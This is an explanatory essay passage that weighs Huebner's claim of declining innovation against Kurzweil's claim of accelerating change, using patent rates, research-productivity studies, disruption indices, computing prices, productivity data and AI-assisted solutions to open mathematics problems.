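The charts also leave the future trend uncertain, since Modis used the same lists to forecast a slowdown. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033. The lack of new milestones favors his forecast over an exponential one, but what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment, and recent events are the hardest to judge.

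### Where the exchange stopped

In October 2005 *The Sunday Times* ran a pessimistic article about the end of progress. The blog posts *The end of the world as we know it?* (2005) and Krupansky's *Rate of innovation headed for technological Dark Ages* (2010) both quote it. The article mentioned the objections from Kurzweil and Drexler and said that Huebner "has so far successfully responded to all these criticisms." Krupansky's extract includes this verdict but none of Huebner's responses. The article also cited Ben Jones, a management professor at Northwestern University, who had found that the average innovator was having less and less impact. Jones's evidence concerns the effort that goes into research, so it could support Huebner's conclusion without showing that his list was sound.

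*Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, the journal that published Huebner's article, also printed comments by Smart and Modis and a response by Huebner. Kurzweil was not one of the commentators, and he did not mention Huebner when he defended his milestone charts in May 2006. There is no known reply from Huebner to Kurzweil, and no known later exchange between them.

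## What the data have shown since 2005

Huebner's event list ends in 2003, so it cannot show whether the rate of innovation fell to its Dark Ages level in 2024, as his curve predicts. Testing this would require a new chronicle that applies Bunch and Hellemans's standard to the last two decades. On his curve, it should list about 23 important events for 2024, compared with about 130 if the rate per person had stayed at its 1873 level. Its compilers would be judging events too recent to judge well, but the gap is large enough that even a flawed list should show which number is closer. His patent series is much easier to update.

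### US patents per person

FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021) gives official yearly counts of patents for inventions whose first-named inventor lived in the United States. The table shows these counts divided by the US population. The 1916 figure, the peak of Huebner's series, includes design patents, so it is slightly too high for this comparison.

| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million people |
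|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 41,900 | 102 | 410 |
| 2005 | 74,637 | 296 | 250 |
| 2013 | 133,593 | 316 | 420 |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 328 | 510 |
| 2020 | 164,572 | 332 | 500 |

The rate passed its 1916 peak by 2013 and was about a quarter above it in 2019, but it has probably fallen since. StatNano's *Total patents in USPTO (Patent)* uses a broader count and shows a 17% fall between 2019 and 2025 in grants to the top-ranked country, which must be the United States. If the official count fell by the same proportion, the rate in 2025 was about 400 per million, roughly the same as in 1916. *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) reports that grants to inventors from all countries have been flat since 2021, at about 325,800 in 2025.

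The series peaks in 1916, falls by well over half, more than triples and then turns down again, so it is neither a bell curve nor an exponential. The rise is only weak support for Kurzweil, although his 2005 book used patents too, in a logarithmic chart that its website lists as *U.S. Patents Granted*. Grants to US residents jumped by 30% between 1997 and 1998 and by 31% between 2009 and 2010, but Americans surely did not become that much more inventive in a single year. The number of grants also depends on how quickly examiners work, what the law lets people patent and how many patents a company wants for one product, and it gives a patent on a trivial improvement the same weight as one on the transistor.

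### More researchers for the same growth

Economists have tried to measure this more directly by comparing the progress in a field with the effort put into it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produce it. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for nearly half a century, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

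Growth stayed the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 94%. In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues put the average decline at 6.8% a year, or a halving about every ten years.

Capability can therefore grow exponentially while output per researcher falls. If chip density doubles every two years, but the number of researchers needed for each doubling rises from 100 to 1,800 over four decades, density grows at a steady exponential rate while the percentage gain per researcher falls by a factor of 18.

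The finding is compatible with Kurzweil's trend but not with his theory of what drives it. In his model with growing budgets, knowledge of computing in effect grows at a percentage rate proportional to spending. Bloom and colleagues test almost the same assumption, with research effort in place of spending. If that assumption had held for chips, the 18-fold increase in research effort would have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks. The comparison is inexact because Kurzweil means all spending on computing, not just research, but the gap between the predicted and actual doubling times is very large.

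Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper, raises a good objection to measuring progress this way. It calls exponential growth an odd baseline, because each doubling is a much larger step than the one before. After twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors per chip as the first did. Even if that takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds about 58,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did at the start. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition is a convenience and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That question suits Kurzweil, whose law predicts exponential growth, but it is less clearly right for Huebner, who counts inventions without asking what percentage improvement each one brought.

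Kurzweil could also answer that chips are only one method, and that progress continues because people keep finding new ones. Bloom and colleagues consider whether research productivity could fall within every product line but hold steady across the whole economy, as people move on from steam power to electricity, the semiconductor and gene editing. They measure output by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth not due to extra labor and capital. They measure effort by US investment in research and other intellectual property, adjusted for the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so new product lines have not made up for the declines within the old ones.

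"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for cancer and heart disease. According to the blog Nintil, a later study extended the result beyond the United States.

Huebner divides by population rather than by the number of researchers, and most of the 41-fold fall comes from the increase in research effort. Growth in total factor productivity fell by a little less than half. The US population rose about 2.4-fold over the same period, so productivity growth divided by population, the nearest equivalent to Huebner's rate, fell about fourfold. The rate given by his own formula falls about threefold between the mid-1930s and 2007. The two declines are similar, but comparing them requires assuming that a 1% gain in productivity always represents the same number of innovations.

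### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), published in *Nature* in 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk studied how often new work makes older work obsolete, using 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2010.

Their measure, the CD index, averages the scores of later works that cite a paper or its references within five years of its publication. A later work scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA gets 0.62, because later researchers cited it without citing the models it replaced. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the structure of electrons gets −0.22, because later researchers kept citing the theorems it used. Both papers presented Nobel-winning work, so a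 low score does not mean that a paper is unimportant.

The average fell steeply in every field. For social science papers it fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and for patents on drugs and medicine from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant. This result matters more for Huebner's claim, since an average can fall simply because minor papers multiply. World population roughly tripled between 1945 and 2010, so the number of highly disruptive papers per person fell by about two thirds. The figure given by Huebner's formula also falls by two thirds over those years, from 13.5 events per billion people to 4.5. This supports the decline he claims better than agreement with another historian's list would, because it doesn't depend on which events a historian found interesting.

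Park and colleagues disagree with the explanation he prefers, though. They argue that if researchers were running out of easy discoveries, different fields should run out at different times, and the declines look too similar for that. They instead blame narrower reading. Scientists and inventors increasingly cite the same popular works, their own earlier work and older work, and Park and colleagues think better habits might reverse the trend. Their argument against depletion is not decisive, because the timing did vary. After about 1980, the decline was modest in the physical and life sciences but remained steep in the social sciences and technology.

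Critics have questioned whether there was a decline. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to papers that the databases record as having no references. Such a paper gets the maximum score if it is cited at all, because no later paper can be recorded as citing its references. If records of old papers are more often incomplete, the average score will fall as record-keeping improves. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that they still found a significant decline using the critics' own data, measure and statistical model. They estimated that it was as large as the difference in score between an average paper and one by a Nobel winner. Petersen and colleagues studied 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and concluded that the trend was "at the level of noise" once they controlled for other factors. That period begins after the steepest part of the reported decline, so their result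 does not contradict the earlier fall.

In February 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues listed 105 studies with evidence on the question in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* and found that a large majority report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory, so it is not a neutral judgment on their critics. The total also overstates the amount of independent evidence, because twenty of the studies drew on one database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and would share any flaw in its records.

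The studies that don't rely on citation data are more persuasive. Bowen and colleagues analyzed the text of US patents and found that the patents' average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. A study by He and Lee compared the features of 4,114 car models from 2014 to 2023 and also found a decline. The inventory lists exceptions too, including a rise in the disruptiveness of AI research after 2014 and a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology. Kurzweil would expect exceptions in these fields, although another study in the inventory reports a decline in AI patents up to 2020.

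### Computing and AI prices

Kurzweil's claim about price-performance is easier to check because he published a formula. For 2023 it gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on his forecasts from Letters from Prometheus, reports that by Kurzweil's own data the real figure was two orders of magnitude lower. The formula gives that lower figure for about 2016, so computing was six or seven years behind schedule.

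Computing fell a hundredfold short of Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, but it still grew enormously, and the result is respectable for a forecast made that early. The shortfall is nonetheless evidence against his double exponential. His formula requires computing to double every eleven months by 2023, and computing would not have fallen so far behind if growth had sped up as he expected.

The price of AI has fallen much faster than his yearly doubling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or halves roughly every three months. This fits Kurzweil's general expectation about information technology very well. However, the figure measures the cost of something AI can already do, and like the price of a transistor, it does not show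 how much research each improvement took.

### The productivity boom that did not arrive

If technology as a whole were speeding up this much, people would probably produce far more per hour. A few months after Huebner's article appeared, the economist Arnold Kling estimated how much more in *Kurzweilomics* (2005). He started from Kurzweil's claim that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, "which to me would imply" that productivity growth does too. By that reasoning, US productivity growth of 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7% in the next decade and 14% in the decade to 2025. Output per worker would rise more than sevenfold in twenty years, and average income would go from $35,000 to over $250,000.

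The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. At that rate, productivity would rise by about half in twenty years.

The 14% figure was Kling's inference, not Kurzweil's forecast, so its failure does not directly refute Kurzweil. Readers pointed out weaknesses in the inference the day Kling linked to his essay on EconLog, a blog hosted by Econlib (2005). Barkley Rosser commented that innovation could double without doubling productivity growth if research has decreasing returns, and noted that patenting had accelerated for decades with little effect on productivity. Another reader, Curt Gardner, observed that computing had become vastly cheaper since 1970 while oil, housing and basic medical care had not. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) likewise criticized believers in the singularity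 for dismissing the limited progress in transport.

Kurzweil could use either point to explain the gap, but both would weaken his argument. Bloom and colleagues found decreasing returns to research, which conflicts with his account of why growth accelerates. If progress is uneven, falling computer prices cannot represent technology in general. He also cannot easily dismiss productivity as the wrong measure. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, one of the basic ideas of his 2005 book is that productivity growth is the major determinant of income growth.

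The same figure fits poorly with Huebner's prediction that the world would have developed 90% of all worthwhile technology by 2018. Productivity growth of 2.1% is above the 1.6% average that Kling gives for 1960 to 1992. One year in one country proves little, and old inventions can keep raising productivity as they spread, but this isn't what one would expect if worthwhile inventions were running out.

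### Open problems in mathematics

The steepest recent rise in a count of important events is in mathematics. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The problems included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved in November while working with its internal Claude models. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that of the 95 problems resolved in 2026 on a wider list of 300, 88 were resolved by AI systems or people working with them. It identifies djbinder as the AI risk researcher Damon Binder.

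World population hardly changes in six months, so the rate per person rose just as sharply. Kurzweil predicted this kind of burst of acceleration. It also fits Huebner's remark that artificial intelligence might raise the rate again if the human brain was the limit. Huebner had told Adler that inventions by machines should count. The burst fits poorly with the view that the ideas themselves had run out, at least in mathematics.

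The count also avoids some of the weaknesses of Huebner's list, for which Bunch and Hellemans decided in retrospect which events had been important. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, so the ranking reflects the interests of many mathematicians rather than the taste of two compilers. Mathematicians had also been discussing these problems while they were still open, so nobody has to guess how important a new result will seem in fifty years.

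The rule is also biased toward problems with well-known names, and it misses discoveries that answer a question nobody had thought to ask, which may be the most important kind. Solvers also can't resolve more than 100 problems from a fixed list of 100, so the yearly count must eventually fall toward zero, however inventive they become. A curve fitted to that count would roughly resemble Huebner's bell, with a ceiling set entirely by the length of the list.

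Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or clinical trial, and a computer can often check it. A new drug or a cheaper battery has to work in the physical world and then be worth its cost, which is the test in Huebner's economic limit. Nobody knows how much of technology resembles mathematics in this respect. In *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, MICDE at the University of Michigan is trying to map the important scientific problems that people could solve with reasoning and computation alone. The project's organizers suspect that these are a meaningful fraction of the total, but they write that nobody has yet addressed the question in an organized way.
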